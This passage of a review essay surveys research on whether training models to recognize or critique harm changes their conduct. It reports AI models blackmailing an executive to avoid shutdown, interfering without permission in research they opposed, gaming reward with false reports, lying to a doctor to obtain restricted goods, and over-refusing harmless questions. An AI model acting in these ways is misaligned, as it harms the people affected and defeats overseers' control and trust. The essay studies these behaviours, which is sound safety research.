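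OpenAI says confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The training was also small, so any shared representations had little chance to change the answers. A larger run might produce some transfer, but the reward would not encourage it.

### Marking harm while leaving the text alone

In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) went further and trained three small chat models to recognize harm while actively discouraging changes to their text. They trained the models to produce a special token, the red flag, whenever an answer is harmful or about to become so, even in the middle of the answer. A company running such a model could watch for the flag and block the answer before a user sees it.

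The training loss has three parts:

L = α₁ L_flag + α₂ D_after + α₃ D_harmless

The α terms are weights. L_flag makes the flag more likely at points in a harmful answer. The two D terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. D_after applies to the part of a harmful answer after the flag, and D_harmless applies to ordinary conversations.

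In the fake bank message from the first section, L_flag trains the model to insert a flag somewhere, perhaps before the false deadline. D_after trains it to continue the message after the flag as the original model would have done. Xhonneux and colleagues chose this approach because safety training that replaces harmful answers with refusals can make a model less useful, whereas adding one token should leave its other abilities nearly intact.

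The tests can't show whether the answers became safer anyway. Xhonneux and colleagues counted a defense as successful if the model refused or if the probability of the flag passed a threshold, which was only 0.1% for two of the models. A model could write the whole scam message and still be counted as a success if the flag's probability passed that threshold. Transfer remains possible, because no term in the loss directly fixes the text that comes before the flag in a harmful answer. Measuring it would require judging the answers while ignoring the flag.

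In a further experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues stored what one model had learned about flagging in a small set of added parameters. They then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the original model on about 100 harmful examples, which removes much of its safety training. Adding the stored parameters to the damaged model recovered a significant amount of safety by the same combined measure. This suggests that the two abilities are separable, since flagging could be moved into a model that had just learned to produce harm.

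Guard models completely separate judging harmful text from generating it, since they never answer the user. In *ThinkGuard*, critique training does seem to have transferred, but from one kind of judging to another. The model gives its verdict before writing the critique, so the critique can't inform the verdict when the model is in use. Yet adding critiques to the training data raised its average F1 score across four benchmarks from 72.3 to 74.8. (F1 is high when a classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms.) Unless the difference is noise, learning to explain harm improved the verdicts through shared parameters.

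The gain was uneven. F1 rose from 56.0 to 63.5 on a collection of toxic conversations but fell from 83.7 to 82.3 on BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the training examples. All of these scores measure classification, as is usual for guard models, so they would not reflect a change in how the model itself answers requests.

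## Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas

Confessions and red flags concern the model's own text, but a model can also learn to judge a choice someone else is about to make. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced one itself. Misconduct in the test fell from 22% to about 1%, even though the training data contained only conversations and the test called for actions such as sending emails.

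### A staged chance to misbehave

The test grew out of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models. In its best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an executive named Kyle is having an affair, and that he plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and replace it with one that has different goals. Honest ways to stop him look hopeless, because colleagues have already failed to change his mind and the chief executive can't be reached. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs and Sonnet 4 in 79%.

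Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, across three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They attribute this to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tools. In support of this, they found that adding descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to existing chat exercises made scores on these tests improve faster.

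### Good conduct with and without reasons

The team first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, Sonnet 4 responded, and another model filtered out the responses that took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good conduct lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%.

Next, they added an instruction when collecting the responses. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only responses that declined the unethical option. These responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

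| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Results were similar when the team cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. "Reasoning" here means the explanation a user would see, because the team switched off the model's separate reasoning mode for these data.

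Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The added instruction changed which values the responses expressed as well as how much they reasoned, because it favored openness and human control, which are close to what the test measures. The two sets of responses also differ less than their labels suggest. In the published example written without the instruction, the model still gives a reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, which is that doing so would compromise its integrity.

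Sonnet 4 may also have had little to learn from the plain transcripts, because it had written them itself. If it behaved well in 78% of the practice scenarios, as it did in the test, then removing the other 22% made each remaining transcript only 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28 times as common in the training data as in the model's ordinary output. That is a faint signal in roughly 3,000 tokens of text. Responses written with the added instruction differed more from what the model usually writes, so training on them could change it more, whatever reasons they contained.

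Filtering can also fail because the text around a harmful action can evidently pass on a bad tendency even after the action is removed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on adversarial tool-use transcripts raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information from 4.6% to about 24%. Training on a version of the transcripts with the harmful actions filtered out raised it to about the same level.

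In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior well beyond the domains used for training. The weak result with Sonnet 4 may therefore reflect the limits of imitating filtered transcripts more than the limits of learning from good conduct in general.

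### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

In the advice dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model assesses the options for the user. Kutasov and colleagues print one example chosen at random. A security architect for a power grid says that attackers are exploiting a rule that requires human approval for any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of the network. The rule followed an incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. The architect asks how far to raise the threshold.

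Claude declines to name a number, saying that the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It warns that if nobody has fixed the cause of the earlier incident, a higher threshold would only allow a larger blackout. It then suggests letting software take small, reversible measures without human approval and speeding up approval for the rest.

Training on three million tokens of such advice worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of ethical reasoning in scenarios that resembled the test. It also carried over better to other situations: the advice-trained model scored best overall for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on held-out measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model trained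 on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

To generate the dilemmas, the team gave a model a summary of the behavior that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked it for relevant principles. The advice therefore addressed the same fault as the test, even though the conversations were about other people's problems.

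### The rewrite that made the difference

To build the dataset, the team divided Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave, into sections and generated dilemmas for them. Claude drafted a user's message, then reviewed and improved it. Next, it wrote a response, with instructions to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to match it more closely.

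Skipping step 4 left misconduct at 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. Skipping step 6 left it at 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%.

So a model could practice advising people on ethical dilemmas and hardly improve. The unrevised responses were already advice, and Claude could see part of the constitution when it wrote them. Similarly, in the mistake-analysis experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding unguided critiques to safe demonstrations brought almost no improvement. In both cases, practice helped only when the judgments were good.

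It is less clear what made the rewritten advice better. Kutasov and colleagues believe the dataset teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but they don't report how the rewrite changed the responses. If some first drafts had recommended bending the rules, the rewrite would have corrected the recommendation along with the reasons. They could have separated these two effects by keeping the recommendations fixed and varying only the quality of the reasons.

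Step 6 uses critique, but as in Constitutional AI, the model trains on the revised response and not on the review that led to it.

### How close is this to critique training?

In the first section's notation, the advice training minimizes G, with the user's dilemma as x and a good answer as y. The answer assesses a proposed course of action, as a critique would, but it also recommends a better one, which makes it a demonstration. In the power-grid example, the response demonstrates restraint by the AI itself, since Claude leaves an important decision about automation to people. Accepting a shutdown that the company has approved takes similar restraint.

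The result is still striking because the model never practiced the behavior that improved. In the fake bank message example, an equivalent experiment would train a model to talk a user out of sending the message, then give the model control of an email account and a reason to send one itself.

Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model only on critiques of bad answers, with the recommended course removed, or on the same recommendations without explanations. Their results show that judgments and demonstrations together can change a model's actions, but not how much the judgments contribute. Zhang and colleagues' critique-only arm is better evidence of that contribution, though their experiment concerned harmful text rather than actions.

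Excerpts from the model's reasoning during the test suggest one way the judgments may have helped. In an excerpt typical of models that choose blackmail, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but proceeds because shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests. After the advice training, a model lists five options, explains what is wrong with threatening Kyle, and decides to comply with the shutdown. It evaluates its own options much as it had learned to evaluate a user's. This fits the third route in the first section, in which a model criticizes its draft while still working on an answer.

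Two excerpts can't show how common this was. The original blackmail test also told models to deliberate before acting, which gave them an opportunity to use any habit of weighing options. An agent that acts without deliberating might benefit less from the training.

### What the team does not claim

Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are no substitute for good reinforcement learning. They do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack (exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task) if its training environments encouraged this. OpenAI's confession experiment supports this caution, because its model kept writing false word counts that earned reward even as it learned to admit to them. Kutasov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models, and they cannot fully explain why the methods work.

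Passing the blackmail test is limited evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld full results on these tests because the model often said it was being tested. Sonnet 4's results are less open to this doubt because Anthropic had pretrained it before publishing the study.

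Anthropic used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a new scenario still exposed problems in both models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated research project to which the models had ethical objections. Opus 4.5 interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs and Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20, though they always told the team. There is no evidence that the training methods caused the interference, but a model that reasons about ethics can evidently still override the people it works for.

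### Teaching reasons before demonstrations

Kutasov and colleagues also taught models reasons without using conversations, by training them on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well and the narration explains why. Training on a large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

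*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) studied how such documents affect what a model learns from demonstrations. A model spec is a document that describes how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining on general text and fine-tuning on conversations. The researchers reason that demonstrations don't determine which principle a model learns. A model that declines to sabotage a rival might have learned that sabotage is wrong, or only that it should decline in similar situations.

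Li and colleagues found that the same demonstrations can teach a model different values, depending on the reasons it has learned first. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed an assistant's preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to the value of affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to pride in American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expresses these preferences. The first copy went on to favor cheaper options in art and transportation, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

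They then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explained, among other things, how fear of termination can distort judgment. They midtrained models on documents about the spec, fine-tuned them on simple conversations, and tested them as email agents that could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced.

| Model | Before | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Midtraining, then demonstrations |
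|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither midtraining nor fine-tuning came close to the combined result on its own. But with enough demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero misconduct without midtraining. Explaining the principles first may mainly reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs.

Li and colleagues also compared reasons with additional rules, which the advice experiment did not do. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind each one or divided each into more detailed rules, keeping the two specs the same length. Both versions led to less misconduct than the original five rules. Explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of this failure from 20%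 to 2%, while extra rules cut it to 12%. Part of the benefit of adding reasons therefore came simply from more detailed guidance.

### Tests outside Anthropic

Li and colleagues worked with members of the *Teaching Claude Why* team, so their study is not independent confirmation. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) is the closest to an outside replication. It used a similar pipeline to write single-turn advice conversations and trained Gemini 3 Flash on them. The model improved on all four safety tests, including a version of the agentic misalignment test and one that checks whether a model acting as a therapist endorses a client's delusions.

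Google DeepMind researchers also found that the critique-and-rewrite stage was the most important one to get right, and they suggest this may be because critique is easier than generation. But they ran few controlled comparisons and did not test advice without reasons. They have therefore confirmed that the method works on another company's model, but not that the reasons are why it works.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on their advice data, which contained no tool use, sometimes made the model worse at using tools. In some tests this can look like good behavior, for example when an agent doesn't blackmail anyone because it is unable to send an email. Mixing in ordinary training data helped. The excerpt from the advice-trained Sonnet 4 shows a deliberate decision to comply, so lost skill is an unlikely explanation for that run, but they do not report the model's tool-use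 scores.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result. The team trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents that describe AIs choosing the right action and explain why they rejected the alternative. After further training in reasoning, the model did no better on average in agent tests than a model not trained on the documents. On most chat tests, documents about misbehaving AIs worked about as well as documents about well-behaved ones. This result is compatible with the one from Li and colleagues, because OpenAI left out safety training and so never followed the documents with demonstrations of good conduct.

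Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They argue that midtraining changes how a model learns from demonstrations only if it has a larger effect with them than without them. If T is the strength of the value, M stands for midtraining and F for fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, the condition is

[T(M and F) − T(F only)] − [T(M only) − T(neither)] > 0.

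This matters because documents that praise America might make a model more pro-American whether or not it learns about cheese. Across six models and two values, the left side was clearly positive in six of twelve cases and marginally positive in a seventh. For Llama, it was 0.16 for pro-American values, but for affordability it was −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, though they had only one training run per condition and could not obtain all of the original code.

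The larger safety result held up better. In their own training runs, Qwen2.5-32B had a misconduct rate of 6% with midtraining and 44% without. But when they replaced 2% of the demonstrations with examples that violated the spec, the rate rose to 31% with midtraining and 65% without. When they replaced 20%, the midtrained model's rate returned to that of the original model. Qwen3-32B was less sensitive to these replacements.

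They found a more extreme version of this weakness in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained the model on documents to follow a charter of fair rules instead of maximizing profit. After fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases where they conflicted. Changing 164 of those examples to favor profit lowered this to 13%.

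Rules without demonstrations also transferred weakly. When the documents covered seven rules but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Even these gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases in the documents with descriptions of the practice.

The model that had switched to profit still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a midtrained model often considered the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

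## Models that recognize harm and still produce it

A model can describe a harm accurately and still cause it. This problem is common, and the model that endorsed a charter of fair rules in conversation and then broke it for profit is an extreme case. If recognizing harm and avoiding it are largely separate abilities, critique training could make a model an excellent judge without changing what it does. Evidence on this comes from experiments that disable parts of a network and from tests in which the same model judges a task and has the chance to carry it out.

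### Disabling the weights behind harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same parameters to produce harmful text and to understand it. The method resembles studies of brain injuries, in which researchers learn how abilities are organized by seeing which ones an injury removes.

They disabled each model's refusals and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests. For every weight W (one of the model's parameters), they then calculated a score:

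I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

Here L is the average loss on the harmful answers, −log p(answer|request). Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), by the same first-order approximation as the transfer formula in the first section. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is −0.1, so removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answers less likely. The weights with the most negative scores therefore contribute most to harmful answers.

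Some of those weights also support ordinary writing, so the team scored every weight again on harmless instructions and exempted the ones that mattered most for those. They then pruned the remaining candidates, meaning they set them to zero, and did no further training. They pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

The team then used eight kinds of attack to try to get harmful answers from one Llama and two Qwen chat models. A grader scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or harmless text) to 1 (full and specific help). Pruning generally made the scores much lower, though it had less effect under the strongest attacks. In one test that combined two attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples restored much of its ability to give harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the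 underlying knowledge.

The weights affected more than one kind of harm. When the team selected weights using only requests for malware, pruning them also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The method can't isolate every ability, since other abilities also declined when the team tried to remove factual recall.

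Pruning did make the models overcautious. Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%.

### Which abilities survived

Orgad and colleagues also pruned the weights behind three related abilities: refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm with a yes-or-no answer. The table shows how removing one ability affected the others in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. When a model would have refused a test, the team used a technique that gets past refusals, so all the figures except the refusal rates reflect what the models could do rather than what they were willing to do.

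| Model and ability removed | Harmful answers (0–1) | Refuses harmful requests | Calls harmful requests harmful | Calls harmless requests harmful | Quality of explanations (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 0.55 | 85% | 99% | 2% | 4.6 |
| Llama, harmful generation | 0.04 | 99% | 100% | 32% | 4.2 |
| Llama, refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 99% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Qwen, none | 0.17 | 100% | 99% | 0% | 5.0 |
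| Qwen, harmful generation | 0.00 | 100% | 90% | 8% | 3.9 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.78 | 4% | 63% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, explanation | 0.51 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 3.7 |
| Qwen, detection | 0.07 | 81% | 0% | 0% | 4.5 |

Both models largely kept the ability to detect and explain harm after losing the ability to produce it. However, Llama began to misclassify about a third of harmless requests as harmful, and Qwen's explanations became noticeably worse.

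Harmful generation and refusal can each fail while the other survives, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. The models still refused without the generation weights, and they still produced harmful answers without the refusal weights. Qwen produced far more harmful answers when its refusal weights were removed. Orgad and colleagues cite a related finding by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that models encode harmfulness and refusal in different directions, or patterns of internal activity.

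The team also separated detection from refusal in Qwen. After they pruned its detection weights, the model answered "no" whenever they asked whether a request was harmful, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. The pruning may simply have biased the model toward answering "no", but its refusals evidently didn't depend on judging the requests correctly when asked. In Llama, the team could not remove detection without also damaging the model's general language ability.

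Other results in the table suggest that the abilities are connected. Pruning refusal made both models worse at explaining harm. Pruning explanation raised Qwen's score for harmful answers from 0.17 to 0.51. Orgad and colleagues suggest that some of the weights used to explain harm also contribute to refusal. If so, training a model to explain harm could strengthen its refusals. The Llama results can't confirm this, because pruning explanation left Llama barely coherent on any question about harm.

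For any two of the four abilities, fewer than 3.3% of the weights selected for either were selected for both. This small overlap doesn't show that real models belong in the middle row of the toy model, where transfer is zero, because the comparison covers only the highest-ranked weights, while the gradient formula adds up effects across all weights. Billions of small shared effects could still produce transfer. The tests also asked models to judge requests, while critique training usually has them judge answers.

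### Agents that judge a task and then carry it out

Behavioral tests show how often models recognize a harm and go ahead anyway. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tested computer-use agents, models that operate a computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Each of its 600 scenarios is an ordinary errand whose harm is apparent only when the agent combines facts from different screens. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei. The session page describes a hot tub at 40°C, but according to Mei's record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C.

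A server log recorded whether the agent confirmed the dangerous booking. The team also ran a harmless version of each scenario (for example, with the tub at 32°C) and a version in which the user stated the danger outright.

Agents built on general-purpose models from Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, confirmed the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before acting. They finished at least 91.8% of the harmless versions, so they were able to do the tasks. When the user stated the danger, the range fell to 1.1% to 22.0%. Stating the danger reduced harmful actions much less in two models trained specifically to operate computers, which still confirmed the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of runs.

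Zhou and colleagues tested whether the models could recognize the harm by showing them the same pages outside the task and asking whether to proceed or stop. Models that reasoned before answering said "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, they had said to stop when asked separately.

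That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The separate test showed the model all the relevant pages at once and asked a direct question, whereas the agent saw the facts several screens apart and had to think of the question itself. An agent that never connects Mei's pregnancy with the temperature of the tub has not knowingly done harm. Missing the connection was the usual failure when models did not reason first. In 98.8% of its harmful runs, one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never mentioned the fact about the person before confirming.

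Agents that did reason often noticed the conflict between the task and safety but carried out the task anyway. One noted that an MRI scan was "dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker" and then booked it. A later build of the DeepSeek model stated the conflict in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, based on classifications of its reasoning by two other models.

The paper's figures imply that, after stating the conflict, the later DeepSeek build went on to do the harm about a fifth of the time and the earlier build about half the time, excluding runs in which the agent chose a safe alternative. Recognizing the harm during the task made stopping more likely but far from certain. Zhang and colleagues found a stronger link in written answers, where visible safety checks almost always led to a safe response.

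The problem extends beyond safety. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced physical dangers with spending limits and similar rules. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke 92.6% of the limits that appeared only on screen, compared with a failure rate of 52.6% for the matching physical dangers. Agents seem to make poor use of what they read on earlier screens, though they do somewhat better when someone's safety is at stake.

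The Claude and GPT models in the study did much better, confirming the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. This is partly because they left more work undone, finishing between 24.2% and 83.6% of the harmless tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 caused no harm in the main test and finished 78.4% of the harmless tasks.

### Phone agents with malicious users

The user in those scenarios meant no harm, but in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), users ask phone agents to post scam advertisements, harass someone or write fake reviews. The researchers based these tasks on Chinese regulations and published enforcement cases. When they tested agents on real phones, a person approved each action and blocked the final harmful step.

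They gave each model 144 of these tasks twice, once as an instruction to carry out and once as a question about whether the task was harmful. The rest of the prompt and the image of the phone's screen stayed the same. As a control, the models judged 144 harmless tasks.

| Model | Judged harmful tasks correctly | Refused at the first step | Judged harmless tasks correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 37.9% | 91.0% |
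| Qwen3.5-Plus | 93.1% | 2.2% | 99.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 84.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 100% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 64.6% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 100% |

The refusal rates come from a larger set of 1,381 tasks, but rates on the 144 tasks were similar. Some models refuse only after the first step, so first-step refusal rates understate how often they refuse. In a test on real phones, GPT-5.4 refused at some point in 76% of 50 tasks. Most of the other agents rarely stopped, and four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks.

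In the incident behind the paper's title, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a diagnosis to get an online doctor to prescribe a restricted product. Sun and colleagues did not report asking that model whether the purchase was harmful, so this alarming case is not evidence that the model recognized the harm.

They also looked for an internal cause and identified neurons that respond more strongly to harmful written questions than to harmless ones, about 4,000 in one model. These neurons were much less active when the model was instructed to do a harmful task than when it was asked to judge the same task. The researchers think that later training on phone tasks may have weakened the model's safety behavior, or that safety training in conversation may not fully carry over to agents. However, the judging prompt contains the word "harmful", which might activate such neurons by itself. The paper doesn't report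 how active the neurons were when the models judged harmless tasks, which would have tested this.

### Condemning a harm and assisting with it

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) measured the gap in written answers across seven kinds of wrongdoing. Five open-weight models responded to 20 scenarios of each kind. Each scenario had two prompts, one to identify the harm and recommend protections and one to help commit the wrongdoing. Each model answered every prompt three times, and another model scored the 4,200 responses.

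The last column of the table shows how often a model identified the harm well but also gave substantial help with it in the same scenario.

| Kind of wrongdoing | Gave harmful help when asked | Identified the harm but helped |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labor exploitation | 49.7% | 39% |
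| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The two columns rise together and are never more than 17 points apart, though they are not exactly comparable because one counts responses and the other counts combinations of model and scenario. For labor exploitation, scientific fraud and surveillance, the models could evidently identify the harm in most of the cases where they helped, so teaching them to identify it would add little.

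Recognition was easy in this test because the prompt told the model that there was a harm to identify, much like the hint behind the guided critiques in the mistake-analysis experiment. A model that can explain a harm when someone points it out may not identify it unprompted. Bugaud also had no human check of the scores, and the main judge, Gemma 3, was one of the five models tested, although a second model's scores closely matched its scores on a sample of 140 responses. Bugaud deliberately chose seven domains that mixed well-policed crimes with loosely regulated harms, so the range of 4% to 79% isn't an estimate for harmful requests in general.

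Bugaud reports "the same dissociation" in commercial models, but the figures show that these models can recognize harm and also avoid producing it. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, discussed the harms when asked to analyze them and gave harmful help in only 0.2% of responses to the other prompts. The test used a finished coding product, so filters outside the model may have contributed to the low rate.

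### Asking for a check first

If models fail to act on what they know because nothing prompts them to consider it, asking them to check for harm should help. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success, in a study of how models handle harmless tasks, such as translation, when the material itself is harmful. In one experiment, six models received 94 hateful passages to translate, with or without an instruction to do a safety check first.

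GPT-3.5 Turbo translated every passage without the check and 27.7% of them with it. The other five models translated fewer than 5% with the check. Each model's action matched its verdict more than 93.5% of the time, so models almost always declined to translate passages they had labeled harmful. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models had been "unwitting accomplices", able to recognize harm but not always doing so.

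Their result is the best evidence that a verdict can control what a model produces, but the conditions were favorable because the harm was plain in a single passage and the verdict came right before the translation. They also tested six old models and only one kind of harm, hateful text.

Agents benefited less. Zhou and colleagues added a sentence to the agent's general instructions telling it to check the screen for anything that would make an action unsafe. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the rate of harmful actions fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it. In a separate experiment, they paused the agent just before the final click and asked whether it should go ahead. This lowered the rate by only 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 points with it. The agent said to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the relevant fact about the person was on the screen,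 but in only 2% to 14% when it had read that fact in an earlier email.

A stricter check worked better for some phone agents. Sun and colleagues had models review their own proposed action and refuse if it was harmful. The refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 95.1% for Seed-2.0-Pro and from 2.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus, about as high as these models' ability to recognize the harm would allow. Among the small models, it rose from zero to 47.9% for GUI-Owl, 28.5% for UI-TARS and 4.9% for AutoGLM. Sun and colleagues say that prompting did not help small models substantially, although the gains for GUI-Owl and UI-TARS look substantial. The check took a lot of extra computation and increased Seed-2.0-Pro's time per task about 2.7 times. A simple safety reminder took much less computation but raised refusals by less than 20 percentage points in the two large models and not at all in the small ones.

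The review prompt asked models for a verdict and told them what to do with it. Critique training usually teaches only the verdict or the reasons for it, so the model would still have to learn when to check and that it should act on the result. Zhang and colleagues observed a habit of checking after critique training, which suggests that some models can learn this for written answers. It is much less certain that the habit would persist through a long task on a computer.

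### Can training connect recognition to action?

The pruning and behavioral studies examined already trained models, and none trained a model to write critiques. They show that a model can recognize harmful output and still produce it, but they can't rule out that training could teach models to avoid producing the harm they recognize.

Training can change how a model's abilities are organized. Orgad and colleagues repeated their pruning on versions of OLMo-3-7B that its developers released from successive stages of training. In the three versions trained to follow instructions, they also disabled refusal and accepted a loss of up to ten points in factual accuracy. Pruning then reduced harmful answers by 38.5% in the version that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, and by 94.1% in the next version, which had also been trained on preferences between answers. The preference stage seems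 to have concentrated harmful generation in fewer weights, though Orgad and colleagues say that a controlled experiment would be needed to confirm the cause. They measured how separate harmful generation was from ordinary abilities, not from the ability to recognize harm, so the result shows only that the organization can change.

Intervening directly on a model's neurons can also bring an agent's actions closer to its judgments. When Sun and colleagues increased the activity of the safety neurons just before the agent's first action, GUI-Owl's refusal rate rose from zero to 65.3%, close to the 68.8% of harmful tasks it could recognize. Its success rate on ordinary phone tasks fell from 61.2% to 58.1%. Sun and colleagues had identified these neurons using plain written questions, so neurons that respond to harm in text can influence actions if they are active at the right moment. Critique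 training might make them more active during a task, but nobody has tested this.

Similar interventions worked less well in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, and it flagged 65 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity ranked a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time. Some of that accuracy may reflect writing style, because doctors wrote most of the hazardous cases for the study, while most of the harmless ones were real patient messages. The most effective way of adjusting the model's internal activity corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but caused it to miss 4 that it had caught. The model was failing to report dangers rather than giving harmful answers, but the results show again that a model can hold useful information that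 does not reach its output.

Bugaud proposes training models on pairs of prompts, so that a model that condemns an act in one setting learns to refuse to assist with it in the other, but does not test this in the paper. This training would probably work better than training on critiques alone. However, it would include demonstrations of refusal, so its success would not show that learning to critique harmful outputs is enough to teach models to avoid producing them.

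Models' ratings of their own harmfulness provide some evidence that judgment and conduct can change together. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average self-rating rose from 0.04 to 0.53 after the first training and fell to 0.19 after the second, although none of the training data involved self-evaluation. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79.

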